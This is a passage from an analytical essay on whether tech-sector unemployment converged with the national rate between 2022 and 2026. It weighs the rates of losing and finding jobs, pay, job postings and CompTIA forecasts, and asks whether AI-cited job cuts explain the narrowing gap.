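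Unemployment also varies widely within tech. Among software developers, the largest tech occupation, it averaged 3.3% in 2025, the same as for tech as a whole. The rate was 10.6% for web developers, 7.8% for web and digital designers and 7.1% for software testers, but these occupations are so small that leaving out all three would lower the 2025 tech rate only from 3.3% to 3.1%. Computer programmers, the occupation whose tasks Claude covered most in Anthropic's study, had a rate of 2.2%, lower than management and professional workers as a whole. That estimate represents only about 8,000 unemployed people, so it is weak evidence that programmers were safe. BLS also counts software developers separately, although they do much of the same work.

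### Losing a job, finding another and pay

A test for equal risk must separate the chance of becoming unemployed from the chance of leaving unemployment. For larger groups, the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks gives a rough estimate of both.

Nationally, 2,475,000 people had been unemployed for less than five weeks in August 2025. They made up about 34% of the unemployed and were equal to 1.5% of the number of people in work. Excluding new entrants to the labour force lowers the 1.5% to about 1.4%, assuming new entrants were as common among the recently unemployed as among all unemployed people. In professional occupations, people unemployed for less than five weeks averaged 33% of the unemployed in 2025 and were equal to 0.9% of the number employed.

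Tech workers probably fall between these groups. If a third of unemployed tech workers left unemployment each month in 2025, as in professional occupations, their average unemployment rate of 3.3% implies that 1.1% of employed tech workers became unemployed each month. If 27% left, as in the information industry, 0.9% became unemployed. In both cases, tech workers were less likely to become unemployed than the average experienced worker, but no quicker to leave it.

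Tech workers' remaining advantage in 2025 seems to have come from keeping their jobs rather than from finding new ones quickly. This fits the evidence that employers slowed hiring more than they increased layoffs, and it explains how the job market can get much harder for tech workers while their unemployment rate stays below average. In December 2025, Tim Herbert of CompTIA described the market as "stuck".

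Long job searches have become more common in the information industry. YCharts lists 22,000 information workers who had been unemployed for 15 weeks or more in March 2022, 31,000 in March 2023, and 70,000 in March 2026. Most information workers don't have tech jobs. Such small counts also vary a lot from month to month, but an increase this large is unlikely to be noise alone.

Other workers were also taking longer to find jobs. The share of all unemployed people who had been out of work for at least 15 weeks rose from about 40% in August 2025 to 43% in August 2026, while the share unemployed for less than five weeks fell from about 34% to 28%. The tech and national job markets can therefore converge even if tech doesn't change, because the national market takes on the same mix of few layoffs and slow hiring.

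Unemployment rates don't measure pay. A developer who loses a well-paid job and takes a lower-paid one counts as employed in both jobs. If many did so, tech workers could lose part of their pay advantage even while the gap between the tech and national unemployment rates widened. Average hourly earnings for all private-sector employees rose by 3.1% in the year to August 2026, to $37.75. Tech pay would have had to grow more slowly than that to converge with the average. The fall in tech unemployment after March doesn't show whether tech pay did so.

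### A lasting change or a temporary narrowing

The best evidence for lasting convergence is that the annual gap shrank steadily from 2022 to 2025 without a recession. Several possible causes of this decline, including AI and offshoring, could persist or grow. The gap in August 2026 was also smaller than a year earlier, even though tech unemployment had fallen since the spring.

The information industry provides some further support. BLS estimates that the industry lost an average of 8,000 jobs a month in the year before August 2026, and another 23,000 in August. Data processing and web hosting companies accounted for 8,000 of the August losses. The industry's unemployment rate was 0.7 percentage points below the unadjusted national rate in March, but 2.5 points above it by October. However, few tech workers work in the industry.

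The recovery in 2026 is the best evidence that the gap between tech and national unemployment narrowed only temporarily in March. The gap roughly tripled by June. Active tech job postings rose from nearly 380,000 in December 2025 to about 603,000 in July 2026. CompTIA found that demand strengthened in September across a broad range of occupations and industries, and reported in December that hiring was well ahead of the previous year. Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, but tech unemployment fell at the same time.

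Forecasts point in the same direction but deserve less weight. CompTIA predicted in March that net tech employment would grow by 1.9% in 2026. It also expects tech occupations to grow about twice as fast as total employment over the next decade, according to CBINEWS. CompTIA sells training for these occupations, and its forecasts of job growth do not estimate how many people will compete for the jobs. Seth Robinson of CompTIA said in August that new postings were levelling off after growing for most of the year.

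The narrowing of the gap to 0.4 points in March was mostly temporary. The gap averaged about 1.0 points across the five months of 2026 in the monthly table, the same as in 2025. This is only an estimate because some of those months use an adjusted national rate, but it suggests that the gap stopped shrinking in 2026. The gap was still smaller than in 2022. With national unemployment at 4.1%, a return to the 2022 gap would require a tech rate of about 2.4%, and the lowest tech rate between January and August was 2.8%.

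The fifth premise is true of the years from 2022 to 2025, when tech workers lost about two-fifths of their advantage over the average worker. Using March 2026 figures to support it exaggerates the loss, and there is little evidence of further losses by August. Despite the convergence, tech workers still seem less likely than other workers to become unemployed.

The premise's causal claim is harder to defend. Most of the total decline in the gap had already happened by 2024, when it had shrunk from 1.7 to 1.2 points. Employers cited AI for only about 17,000 job cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined, far too few to explain that decline. The gap widened in the spring of 2026, when AI-cited cuts grew much larger.
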